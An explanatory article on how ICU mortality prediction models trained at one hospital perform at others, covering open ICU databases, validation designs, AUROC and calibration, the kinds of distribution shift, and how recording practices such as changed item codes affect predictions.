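# Intensive care mortality models trained at one hospital and used at others: how differences between hospitals affect their predictions

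## What is an ICU mortality model, and what data is it built on?

An ICU mortality model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient in an intensive care unit (ICU) will die, using facts from the patient's electronic record such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Researchers have published hundreds of these models. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit* that most prediction models for intensive care were trained on data from a single hospital. But hospitals differ in which patients they admit, how staff record facts, and how doctors test and treat. A model that gives the right probability at the hospital where it was trained (the source hospital) may therefore give the wrong one at the hospital where doctors want to use it (the target hospital).

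An ICU gives advanced monitoring or support to patients whose organs are failing or might fail. The specialty began during a polio epidemic in which many patients needed a mechanical ventilator for weeks (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). Most stays are now much shorter. In the roughly 200,000 US stays that the paper describes, the median was about a day and a half, and the most common diagnoses included sepsis, heart attack and stroke. About 5.4% of the stays ended with a death in the unit, or 9.0% if deaths later in the same hospital admission are counted, so it matters which of the two outcomes a model predicts.

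### From the record to a probability

Intensive care units record patients' condition and treatment in detail. Bedside monitors measure heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen continuously, and nurses check the readings and chart them about once an hour. Laboratory results include the time of each blood draw. Staff also record infusions, ventilator settings, drug orders and urine output. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a Boston hospital that keeps this information in two systems. A hospital-wide record holds laboratory values, orders and billing codes, and a bedside system holds infusions and charted observations. Staff entered the data to treat patients and bill for the treatment, so researchers who used it later had to work with whatever had been recorded.

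To build a mortality model, developers first choose when it will make its prediction, usually 24 or 48 hours after the patient enters the unit. The model may use only data recorded by then. PhysioNet, the online archive that distributes most open ICU data, ran a public competition in 2012 on predicting in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of a stay, and that window is still common.

The window also determines which patients the model covers. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) started with 65,366 adults' first ICU stays in Boston, of which only 31,142 lasted at least 48 hours. Most of the other patients left the unit earlier and survived, but 1,994 died there within 48 hours. A 48-hour model can't be used for either group. Of the patients who stayed at least 48 hours, 13.4% died before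 leaving the hospital.

Next, the developers convert the record into numbers. Uddin and colleagues took 15 vital-sign variables and 27 laboratory tests and summarised each by its last value, mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and the number of times staff had measured it. The only other inputs were age and sex. The number of measurements describes what staff did and reflects the patient's condition only indirectly.

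The simplest way to get from inputs to a probability is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here the x's are the inputs and the b's are weights, which a fitting procedure chooses so that the probabilities match the outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. The sum z is the logarithm of the odds of death, which are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A patient with z = −2 has a risk of about 12%. If a worse blood test adds 1 to z, the risk rises to about 27%. The constant b₀ sets the general level of risk, so it reflects the death rate of the source hospital.

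Some models replace the weighted sum with more flexible methods. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and neural networks pass the inputs through layers of adjustable functions. Regression is still common, however. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on open ICU databases up to August 2022 in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*. They found that nearly half of 594 prediction studies used linear or logistic regression and about 40% used neural networks, with some studies using both.

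A model can have two problems even at the hospital where it was trained. The first is leakage, where an input contains information from after the moment of prediction. An earlier version of the model by Uddin and colleagues included the total length of the ICU stay, which is known only once the patient leaves. The developers found the error in an audit, removed the input and replaced the earlier results. They also left out billing diagnoses because coders typically assign them at discharge. The second problem is that a model's outputs may not match patients' actual risk of death, even if they lie between 0 and 1. Uddin and colleagues trained their neural network on batches with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, a common technique when deaths are rare. As a result, its raw outputs overstate every patient's risk and need a separate correction.

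### The older severity scores

Doctors had formulas for predicting mortality long before machine learning reached the ICU. The best known are APACHE (Acute Physiology, Age, and Chronic Health Evaluation) and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score). APACHE IV, from 2006, is a logistic regression that combines physiological measurements from the first 24 hours with chronic illnesses, treatments and the diagnosis on admission. SAPS II, from 1993, uses fewer variables. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) built a model on SAPS II variables, using 12 physiological measurements, age and whether the patient was admitted for planned surgery. For each measurement they took the worst value from the first day, such as the lowest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness.

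These scores are mainly used to compare ICUs. A unit that takes sicker patients will have more deaths, so its raw death rate would make its care look worse than it is. Adding up the predicted risks of a unit's patients gives its expected number of deaths, which managers can compare with the actual number. Health services use the same adjustment when they study costs and resource use. Severity scores also help guide bedside decisions about interventions and resource allocation, according to *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025).

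These uses require different kinds of accuracy. In a comparison of units, errors about individual patients can cancel out over thousands of stays, so the main problem is a general tendency to predict too many or too few deaths. A doctor deciding about one patient relies on a single prediction, so any error in it is not averaged out.

APACHE IV excludes patients with burns, some transplant patients, very short stays and ICU readmissions during the same hospital stay. It also needs a diagnosis within the first day. About a third of the stays that Pollard and colleagues describe have no APACHE IV prediction. According to its description on PhysioNet, a newer free score, GOSSIS-1, has performed well in Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

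### The databases

Nearly all the research on how these models perform at other hospitals uses five open databases. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) document two releases of data from one hospital in Boston. The eICU database covers US hospitals whose ICUs take part in a telehealth programme run by the equipment maker Philips, in which a remote team monitors patients and advises bedside staff. AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID each come from one European centre. Johnson and colleagues give their sizes, and *Association between statin administration and outcome in patients with sepsis*, which used the Dutch data, gives the years the Amsterdam data cover.

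| Database | Hospitals | Country | Years | ICU stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | United States | 2001–2012 | over 60,000 |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | United States | 2008–2022 | 94,458 |
| eICU | 208 hospitals in the Philips programme | United States | 2014–2015 | 200,859 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | One academic medical centre | Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 23,106 |
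| HiRID | Bern University Hospital | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | almost 34,000 |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap by several years and can contain the same patients. The Boston hospital does not take part in the Philips programme, so eICU is independent of both datasets.

The patient populations differ widely between databases. For their 2023 comparison, Rockenschaub and colleagues used four of the databases to predict, at the end of a patient's first day in the ICU, whether the patient would die there. ICU mortality among eligible stays was 5.5% in eICU, 7.3% in MIMIC-IV, 8.2% in HiRID and 15.8% in Amsterdam. Surgical admissions made up 72% of the Amsterdam stays and 19% of those in eICU.

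MIMIC became the usual training set largely because it was easy to get. Researchers anywhere can use it for free after completing a course on research with human participants and signing a data use agreement, and approval may take little more than a week. Johnson and colleagues, who maintain the database, credit this permissive access for the wide use of MIMIC-III. Consistent with this, 905 of the 1,307 clinical papers that Kallout and colleagues found used MIMIC-III, while 196 used eICU, six used AmsterdamUMCdb and none used HiRID. At least half of the papers covered a period of exactly 11 years, the span of MIMIC-III. Among 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in the ICU, Rockenschaub and colleagues found that 60% used MIMIC and 21% used eICU.

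Stricter access terms are probably only part of the reason researchers use HiRID less than MIMIC-III. HiRID's owners review each request, but the dataset also appeared about five years after MIMIC-III, and researchers tend to stay with data for which others have already written code.

eICU is large, but its hospitals were not chosen at random. They are the ones that had joined the telehealth service. The database holds a random sample of their patients, drawn in proportion to each hospital's share of the programme's admissions. Only 19 of the 208 hospitals are teaching hospitals, and only 13 are known to be in the Northeast. The 23 hospitals with 500 beds or more supply 37% of the stays, while the 46 with fewer than 100 beds supply 6%. An average over all eICU patients is therefore weighted towards large hospitals, even though most hospitals in the database are not large. eICU is a useful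 test for a model from a Boston academic centre because the setting is quite different. The results are weaker evidence about US hospitals without remote monitoring, and weaker still about hospitals abroad.

The standard external test set, eICU, is also old. The version that Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) released as *eICU Collaborative Research Database* was still current in 2026, and its data come from care given more than a decade ago.

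Several newer collections span more than one hospital, though none is as easy to obtain as MIMIC. The easiest of them to obtain is the Northwestern ICU database (NWICU), first released in November 2024, which *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) describes as covering 12 hospitals around Chicago. The largest is CRITICAL, from four US academic centres. *The CRITICAL Records Integrated Standardization Pipeline (CRISP)* (2025) counts 371,365 patients in it, while the CRITICAL Consortium reports more than 400,000. CRITICAL includes visits before and after the ICU stay, with a median of about three years of data per patient. But only people at accredited US universities that have signed an agreement with the consortium can use it, and more than 70% of the papers in the count by Kallout and colleagues had corresponding authors outside the United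 States.

Other projects keep tighter control of their data. CHoRUS, a US project, had 23,400 admissions from 14 hospitals in November 2024, according to Bridge2AI's *CHORUS Dataset Documentation*, and grants access case by case. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* describes a consortium that agreed on a common layout for ICU records. Each member converts its own data and runs shared analysis code on them. The first studies covered 94,356 patients in 33 US hospitals. Outsiders can use the format, but the patient records are not openly available.

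*Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues, 2026) describes the released records of 30,599 adult ICU patients from one Brazilian hospital. Despite its name, the dataset has no connection to the Boston patients. Its table of deaths has only 46 rows, which is very unlikely to be complete for so many patients, so the dataset can't yet be used for serious mortality modelling.

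### Internal, temporal and external validation

A model nearly always appears accurate on the patients it was trained on, so developers test it on others. In internal validation, the test patients come from the same hospital and period as the training patients, and are usually a random share that the developers set aside. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same hospital. In external validation, developers apply the unchanged model to patients from a hospital whose data was not used in training.

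Uddin and colleagues tested their model internally, temporally and externally. They trained it on 14,172 Boston stays from 2008 to 2016, used 3,037 more to choose settings, and tested it internally on another 3,038 from those years. The temporal tests used 6,142 stays from 2017 to 2019 and 4,753 from 2020 to 2022. The external test used 54,696 stays from 205 eICU hospitals, none of which were used to train the model or to correct its predicted risks afterward. Because the eICU stays date from 2014 and 2015, within the training period, a drop in performance there would point to the change of hospital more than to the passage of time.

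Definitions of an external test vary. Under TRIPOD, a widely used reporting guideline for prediction models, testing a model on data from a new time period counts as external. Rockenschaub and colleagues' 2025 review required a geographically distinct hospital, and only 84 of its 572 studies met that requirement. The stricter definition is more relevant to transfer between hospitals, and two common study designs don't meet it. The first is training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV, since both datasets come from the same Boston hospital. The second is randomly splitting all eICU patients into training and test sets, because the same hospitals then appear in both sets, even though eICU covers 208 hospitals. Researchers can instead split the data by hospital, using the anonymous code eICU keeps for each one. Singh and colleagues used these codes to train a model at each of the ten largest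 hospitals and test it at the other nine.

### Measures of performance

The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Suppose 100 patients died and 900 survived, which makes 90,000 pairs of one death and one survivor. With an AUROC of 0.80, the patient who died has the higher risk in 72,000 of those pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed, the median AUROC was 0.840 for the researchers' own models and 0.733 for the established scores they chose for comparison. Some of that gap arises because most of the new models were tested on the same database they were built from, as about nine in ten papers in the review used a single database.

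The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by predicted risk. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though a patient whose risk was correctly predicted as 40% would now be given 20%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so checking it would reveal the error. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% die.

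Two numbers summarise calibration, both on the log-odds scale. The calibration intercept shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. It is the amount that must be added to every patient's predicted log-odds to make the predicted number of deaths match the actual number, so its ideal value is 0. An intercept of −0.69 means the true odds of death are about half the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20% should have been about 11%.

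The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are too spread out or too close together. Analysts fit a new logistic regression with the predicted log-odds as its only input, and the slope is the weight on that input. The ideal is 1. With a slope of 0.5 and no overall shift, the predictions are too extreme at both ends, so patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. Singh and colleagues interpret a slope below 1 as a sign of overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. A slope above 1 means the predicted risks are too close to the average.

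The standardized mortality ratio (SMR) is the number of observed deaths divided by the number the model predicted. If the risks of 1,000 patients add up to 120 deaths and 90 patients die, the SMR is 0.75. The SMR can be 1 even when the predicted risks are wrong, because errors can offset each other. For example, a model might predict a risk of 2% for 500 patients, of whom 6% die, and 22% for another 500, of whom 18% die. It predicts 120 deaths in total and 120 occur, but it underestimates the risk for the first group and overestimates it for the second.

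Managers also use the SMR to compare ICUs. They assume the model is accurate, so they read an SMR of 0.75 as a sign of good care. Someone testing the model assumes instead that the hospital's care is average, and reads the same figure as a sign that the model predicts a third too many deaths. When the model comes from another hospital, neither can tell from the SMR alone which reading is right.

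## What does a change of patients do to a model?

Two hospitals can measure, record and treat in the same way and still have different patients. A model trained at one and used at the other may then rank patients less well, estimate their risks incorrectly, do both or do neither, depending on how the patients differ.

Statisticians use two variables to describe how patients can differ between hospitals. X is a patient's inputs, such as age and first-day laboratory results, and Y is the outcome, 1 for death and 0 for survival. P(X) is the mix of patients at a hospital, and P(Y) is its death rate. P(Y|X), read as "Y given X", is the chance of death for patients with a particular set of inputs. A mortality model estimates this chance. P(X|Y) describes the inputs of patients who died and, separately, of those who survived.

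### Covariate, label and conditional shift

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the chance of death given those inputs, stays the same. A hospital might have more 80-year-olds, for example, but patients with the same inputs die as often there as elsewhere. In conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes, so patients with the same inputs have a different chance of dying. Label shift is a change in the death rate P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. More patients might die, but those who die have the same mix of inputs as those who die elsewhere, and survivors have the same mix as survivors elsewhere.

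| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Ranking (AUROC) | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The mix of patients | The risk for given inputs | Can rise or fall | Holds, if the model was right for every kind of patient |
| Label | The death rate | The picture of those who die and those who survive | Holds | Off by the same log-odds for everyone |
| Conditional | The risk for given inputs | Nothing that a model can rely on | Can suffer | Suffers |

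The pattern in the table arises because the AUROC and calibration depend on different distributions. The AUROC compares the predicted risks of patients who died with those of survivors, so it depends on P(X|Y). Calibration compares a predicted risk with the share of such patients who die, so it depends on P(Y|X). *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves both results. The proof for calibration assumes that the model was perfectly calibrated for every kind of patient at the source hospital, and that the target hospital has no kind of patient that the source lacked. If a model already underestimates the risk of patients over 85, it will be worse calibrated at a hospital with more of them, even under a pure covariate shift.

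The categories overlap. A label shift also changes P(Y|X), though only by moving every patient's log-odds by the same amount. A covariate shift usually changes the death rate too, because sicker patients are more likely to die, so a difference in death rates isn't enough to tell which kind of shift has occurred.

### When only the death rate changes

Bayes' rule splits a patient's log-odds of death into two parts:

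log-odds of death given X = log-odds of death overall + log [ P(X | died) / P(X | survived) ]

The last term measures how much more common the inputs are among patients who die than among patients who survive. Label shift doesn't change this term, so the predictions need correcting only for the change in the overall death rate.

Rockenschaub and colleagues found ICU death rates of 15.8% in Amsterdam and 5.5% in eICU. In log-odds these are −1.67 and −2.84, a difference of 1.17. Suppose the two populations differed only by a label shift, and a model trained in Amsterdam gave an eICU patient a 30% risk of death. The log-odds of 30% are −0.85. Subtracting 1.17 gives −2.02, a corrected risk of about 12%. The model would overstate every eICU patient's odds of death by a factor of 3.2. Its calibration intercept would be −1.17, but its calibration slope would still be 1 and its AUROC would not change.

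A lower death rate also means that a smaller share of the model's alarms are correct. Suppose the model raises an alarm when the predicted risk passes some threshold, and that it does so for 80% of the patients who will die (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 80% of those who will survive (its specificity). Label shift doesn't change either percentage. Among 1,000 patients with a death rate of 15.8%, the model raises 126 correct alarms and 168 false ones, so 43% of alarms are right. At a death rate of 5.5%, it raises 44 correct alarms and 189 false ones, so only 19% are right. Nurses at the second hospital would find the alarms much less useful, even though the model's AUROC, sensitivity and specificity would be the same.

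Pure label shift is easiest to find where someone has selected patients by their outcome, as Uddin and colleagues did when they trained their network on balanced batches of deaths and survivors. Between real hospitals, label shift rarely explains the whole difference. If the Amsterdam patients were simply sicker, and their inputs showed it, the shift would be in P(X). A patient with a 30% risk in Amsterdam would then have a 30% risk in an eICU hospital too, and "correcting" it to 12% would introduce an error. The target hospital needs its own patients' outcomes to tell these cases apart. With enough of them, it can estimate the calibration intercept, which would be near −1.17 under the label shift and near 0 under the covariate shift.

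Part of the gap between 15.8% and 5.5% also comes from how Rockenschaub and colleagues chose their patients. They left out stays shorter than 30 hours to exclude patients who were about to die or go home when the model made its prediction. That removed about half of the Amsterdam stays, which had a median length of 24 hours, and 38% of the eICU stays. As a share of all stays before this exclusion, the same deaths come to 8.0% in Amsterdam and 3.4% in eICU, and the difference in log-odds shrinks by about a quarter, from 1.17 to 0.90.

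### When the patients become more alike

The less patients differ in their true risk of death, the lower the AUROC that any model can reach. If every patient in a unit had a 15% risk, a perfect model would give each of them 15%, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would rank no patient above another.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a formula for this effect. Take a correct model, and suppose that its log-odds follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation s among those who died and among survivors. For the model to be correct, the average log-odds of those who died must then be higher by exactly s². The difference between a randomly chosen death and a randomly chosen survivor has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2, so the chance that it is positive is

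AUROC = Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. With s = 1.5 the AUROC is 0.86, and with s = 1.2 it is 0.80. The AUROC has fallen by 0.06, about as much as would worry most developers, yet every single predicted risk is right.

When deaths are rare, s is also roughly the spread of log-odds across all patients, which is easier to picture. At a death rate of around 10%, using the overall spread makes the formula's AUROC two or three hundredths too high. The formula worked tolerably well when Austin and Steyerberg tested it on data from 9,298 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with a heart attack. For a model of death within 30 days with many inputs, it predicted an AUROC of 0.855, and the actual value was 0.853. For age alone, whose distribution is less like a bell curve, it predicted 0.790 against an actual 0.759. *Heterogeneity in coronary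 heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse, to recover the spread of risk from a published AUROC.

A wider range in how sick patients are can also raise a model's AUROC without making the model better. If a new hospital admits both very healthy and very sick patients, the model will have a higher AUROC there than at the hospital where it was trained.

van Amsterdam argues that models of future events should be especially prone to this. The reasoning is that a change in case mix alters causes, while the process that leads from cause to effect stays the same. In prognosis the inputs come before the outcome, so a new case mix means a covariate shift, and the AUROC should vary while calibration holds. In diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so a new case mix means a label shift, and the reverse should happen. As a test, van Amsterdam took 1,170 external validations of 342 heart disease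 models from a published review. Relative changes in AUROC had a variance about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the review had no figures on calibration, so the data could test only half of the theory.

On van Amsterdam's account, a changed AUROC with steady calibration at a new hospital is better evidence that a prognostic model will work elsewhere than no change in either. If neither changes, the two hospitals probably had much the same patients, so the result is weak evidence, although developers are usually pleased with it.

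### Why real hospitals mix all three

ICU patients differ between hospitals partly because hospitals differ in whom they send to the ICU. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, which tested a model for children in hospital, lists free ICU beds, nursing capacity, the availability and training of doctors, and local protocols among the factors that determine ICU admission. A hospital with few beds keeps them for the sickest patients. This removes low-risk patients, which narrows the spread of risk and lowers the model's AUROC. Other hospitals have rules that add low-risk patients. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a study of Boston patients, notes that some people with stroke enter the ICU only because local protocol requires monitoring after clot-dissolving treatment.

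Step-down units have a similar effect to a shortage of beds. They monitor patients more closely than an ordinary ward but provide less support than an ICU, so a hospital that has one can place its moderately ill patients there. It can also move recovering patients out of the ICU sooner, which shortens ICU stays and changes which patients are still in the ICU when a model makes its prediction at 24 or 48 hours.

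Referrals also change the mix of patients. Smaller hospitals send their most complicated cases, which they can't treat, to large academic hospitals. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) points to safety-net hospitals, which treat patients regardless of their ability to pay and so have quite different patients from academic hospitals.

A change of patients can produce a conditional shift, as surgery shows. After a planned heart operation, patients usually arrive in the ICU sedated and on a ventilator, so their measurements can resemble those of someone dangerously ill, but most recover quickly. Suppose that a group of patients have identical inputs, that the surgical ones have a 2% risk of death and the others a 20% risk, and that the model has no input for the type of admission. If 19% of the group are surgical, as in eICU, the correct risk for the group is 16.6%. If 72% are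 surgical, as in Amsterdam, it is 7.0%. P(Y|X) changes even though no patient's own risk does, because X leaves out the type of admission. The models of Uddin and colleagues and of Rockenschaub and colleagues both lack this input. Amsterdam's death rate was still higher than eICU's, so other differences must have outweighed the effect of surgery there.

Omitted facts like these are the main reason to doubt that any two hospitals differ only by a covariate shift. *I-SPEC* (2020) offers some evidence from ICU patients in three hospitals. It used data from the first 24 hours to draw a graph of likely causes and effects. Ten variables were directly linked to death, but only age appeared as a cause of it. The type of admission, for instance, was linked to death through the unrecorded illness that had brought the patient in. When an illness that is not directly recorded affects both the inputs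 and the outcome, and is more common at one hospital than at another, both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change. van Amsterdam's scheme then gives no guarantee about ranking or calibration. The graph was estimated from the records of one hospital network, so the exact number of causes deserves less weight than the general pattern.

Data from multiple hospitals also appear to combine several kinds of difference. Across the 179 eICU hospitals that Singh and colleagues studied, the middle half had death rates between 3.9% and 9.3%. Among the ten largest, the distribution of inputs differed significantly between every pair. Age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory tests appeared to vary directly with the hospital, and the remaining inputs only because these did. In their reporting guidance, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using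 clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) expect hospitals to differ simultaneously in their patients, their baseline risk, the effects of the inputs and the frequency of the outcome.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) presents a method for dividing a loss of accuracy among several shifts, under some assumptions. The method starts from the source data and replaces distributions, such as that of age, with the target hospital's versions in every possible combination. It does this by reweighting the source patients, and credits each distribution with its average effect on the error. In one test, a mortality model was moved from four Midwestern eICU hospitals to four Southern ones. Its Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by 0.0366. Age accounted for 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%. The developers had deliberately changed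 the share of older patients in the Midwestern data to create a larger shift, so the result shows that the method can detect a known cause, but doesn't measure how much age matters between real regions. The method also needs a correct causal graph, drawn beforehand. And because a covariate shift can do more damage where P(Y|X) has also changed, the shares are averages over combinations of shifts that no hospital has ever had.

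### Separating a new case mix from a faulty model

A hospital that sees a lower AUROC than the developers reported needs to know whether its patients are harder to rank or the model's weights are wrong for them. The most direct check is to train a second model on the hospital's own data and compare the two on the same patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend this and give an example from sepsis prediction. A model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 on the same MIMIC-IV patients. The imported model was therefore well short of what was possible, even though its AUROC had risen. The comparison requires enough local patients to train a decent model, and many hospitals want to import a model because they have too few.

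*External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposes benchmarks, one of which is the AUROC that a model would have at the target hospital if all its predicted risks were correct. To calculate it, an analyst uses each patient's predicted risk to simulate whether that patient dies. A patient with a 20% risk dies in about a fifth of the simulations. After at least 100 simulations per patient, the analyst calculates the AUROC against the simulated outcomes. The difference between this benchmark and the AUROC at the source hospital comes from case mix. Any further difference between the benchmark and the AUROC for real outcomes comes from incorrect weights.

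Simulations in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) show why the benchmark is useful. In one scenario, the model was correct, but patients at the new hospital were more alike. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the benchmark was also 0.88, so the model needed no repair. In another, patients at the new hospital were more varied, and the model's single input had a weaker effect than the model assumed. The AUROC was 0.92 at both hospitals, but the benchmark was 0.96, which showed that the model was wrong for the new patients. A new model fitted at the second hospital would also have reached only 0.92, because refitting a model with one input can't improve how it ranks patients. The original model's predicted risks were too extreme, with a calibration slope of about 0.67.

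Both patterns appear in real data. Nieboer and colleagues trained a model of death after head injury on one clinical trial, where its AUROC was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other studies, where its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. In one study the AUROC was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so the drop from 0.71 was almost entirely due to the patients being more alike. Another study had nearly the same AUROC, 0.69, but its benchmark was 0.77, and a refitted model reached 0.73. Judged by AUROC alone, the model would have seemed equally good in both studies.

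A classifier can also measure how different two groups of patients are. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, fit what they call a membership model, a logistic regression that tries to tell which of the two groups a patient belongs to from the inputs and the outcome. If its AUROC is near 0.5, the groups are nearly indistinguishable, and the test mostly shows that the model works again on the same kind of patient. A higher value makes it a real test of transfer. Their example was a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg:

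| Test group | AUROC of the membership model | AUROC of the clot model (0.79 at the source) | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, general practice | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Second, general practice | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Third, hospital care | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The clot model ranked patients better in the two groups that were less like its source patients, because the risks in those groups were more spread out. In the first group, which the membership model could barely tell from the source, the clot model's predicted risks were clearly too high, so similar patients don't guarantee correct predictions. In ICU data, Singh and colleagues measured how much the inputs differed between each pair of hospitals and found that the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of AUROC or calibration. The membership model is better for describing a test than for predicting its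 result, but it is still used, for instance in *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*.

Some newer methods use weights to adjust for case mix. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues weight patients so that different test groups have a comparable case mix. Any remaining difference in AUROC then suggests that the model itself is the cause. Ulichney and Coston use weights to estimate a model's error at a target hospital before its patients' outcomes are known. When averaging the error, they give more weight to patients in the source data who resemble the target hospital's patients. In tests on eICU data, their full method, which also accounts for missing outcomes in the source data, estimated the error more accurately than simpler methods did.

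The estimate holds only if P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, and Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that nobody can test this directly with the data available before the model goes into use. A hospital can therefore use the method to detect a harmful change in case mix, but not to rule out errors caused by patient differences that the inputs miss.

### Deaths that happen somewhere else

Most of these models predict death in the ICU or death in hospital. Both outcomes depend on where the patient dies, and hospitals differ in where they care for dying patients. In the full eICU database, about 40% of hospital deaths occurred after the patient had left the ICU. A unit that moves dying patients to an ordinary ward will record fewer ICU deaths than one that keeps them, even if just as many of its patients die.

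Discharge to a hospice, which cares for people at the end of life, also lowers the number of deaths recorded in hospital. According to the Boston stroke study, patients whose doctors had switched to comfort care alone had probably gone to a hospice, so the hospital's records would count them as survivors. A model trained on such records learns to predict the risk of dying before discharge, which depends partly on Boston's discharge practices.

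Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of dying in hospital for 100 patients and a 5% risk for another 900. If the model is right, 105 of them die in hospital, and the AUROC is 0.76. A second hospital has identical patients and care, but sends 30 of the 60 dying high-risk patients to a hospice, so it records only 75 deaths. Its SMR is 0.71, which a manager could easily mistake for excellent care, and the AUROC falls to 0.66 because 30 of the patients with the highest predicted risk now count as survivors. Lowering every patient's log-odds by the same amount would correct the predicted total, but the predictions for low-risk patients, which were correct before, would become too low, and those for high-risk patients would still be too high.

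Transfers cause errors at both the sending and the receiving hospital. A small hospital that sends its sickest patients to a larger one records them as leaving alive. Some US hospitals also send patients who need a ventilator for weeks to long-term acute care hospitals, and don't count deaths that happen there. A transferred patient may already have had a day or more of treatment, so measurements from the first 24 hours at the receiving hospital can make the illness look less severe than it is, and the model may underestimate the risk.

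Using death within a fixed period, such as 30 days after admission, as the outcome removes most of this dependence on discharge habits if deaths are recorded wherever they occur. This requires a link to a death registry or other follow-up, because a hospital's own records often end when the patient leaves.

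## How do hospitals record the same facts differently?

Two hospitals could treat the same patient in the same way and still store different data. One might record a temperature in Celsius, as 38.5, and the other in Fahrenheit, as 101.3, or they might file the same heart rate under different codes. A model's predictions depend only on the stored data, so if the same value has different meanings at the source and target hospitals, there is a conditional shift even when the patients are identical.

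### Item codes, and what happened when Boston changed systems

Charting software stores each kind of measurement under a code, and each system has its own codes. In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data changed its bedside software from Philips CareVue to MetaVision. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, and the other charted items also got new codes. The hospital presumably kept treating similar patients in similar ways, so the switch is a natural experiment on the effect of recording alone.

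Nestor, McDermott and colleagues used the switch to test mortality models in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). MIMIC-III disguises the dates of care, so they obtained permission to see the real year of each stay. They took 21,877 first ICU stays of at least 36 hours and predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of data. For each year from 2003 on, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. With 181 vital signs and laboratory tests as inputs, each under its original code, the AUROC of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Heart rate was no longer recorded as item 211 after the switch, so a model trained only on that code had no heart rate for new patients, even when it had been measured.

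The researchers then grouped the 181 items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, such as heart rate or glucose, converted each group to one unit and averaged its values. This made all four kinds of model more stable:

| Model | Largest fall in AUROC, original items | Largest fall in AUROC, grouped concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
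| GRU-D (a similar network that also tracks gaps in the data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Logistic regression's performance fell less than the other models' on the original items, partly because it was lower to begin with. Its AUROC averaged only 0.64 over the test years, against 0.81 with grouped concepts. Most models didn't recover quickly when retrained each year on the original items, probably because old records still far outnumbered new ones. Automatically grouping items by the words in their descriptions helped some models, but less than grouping by experts did.

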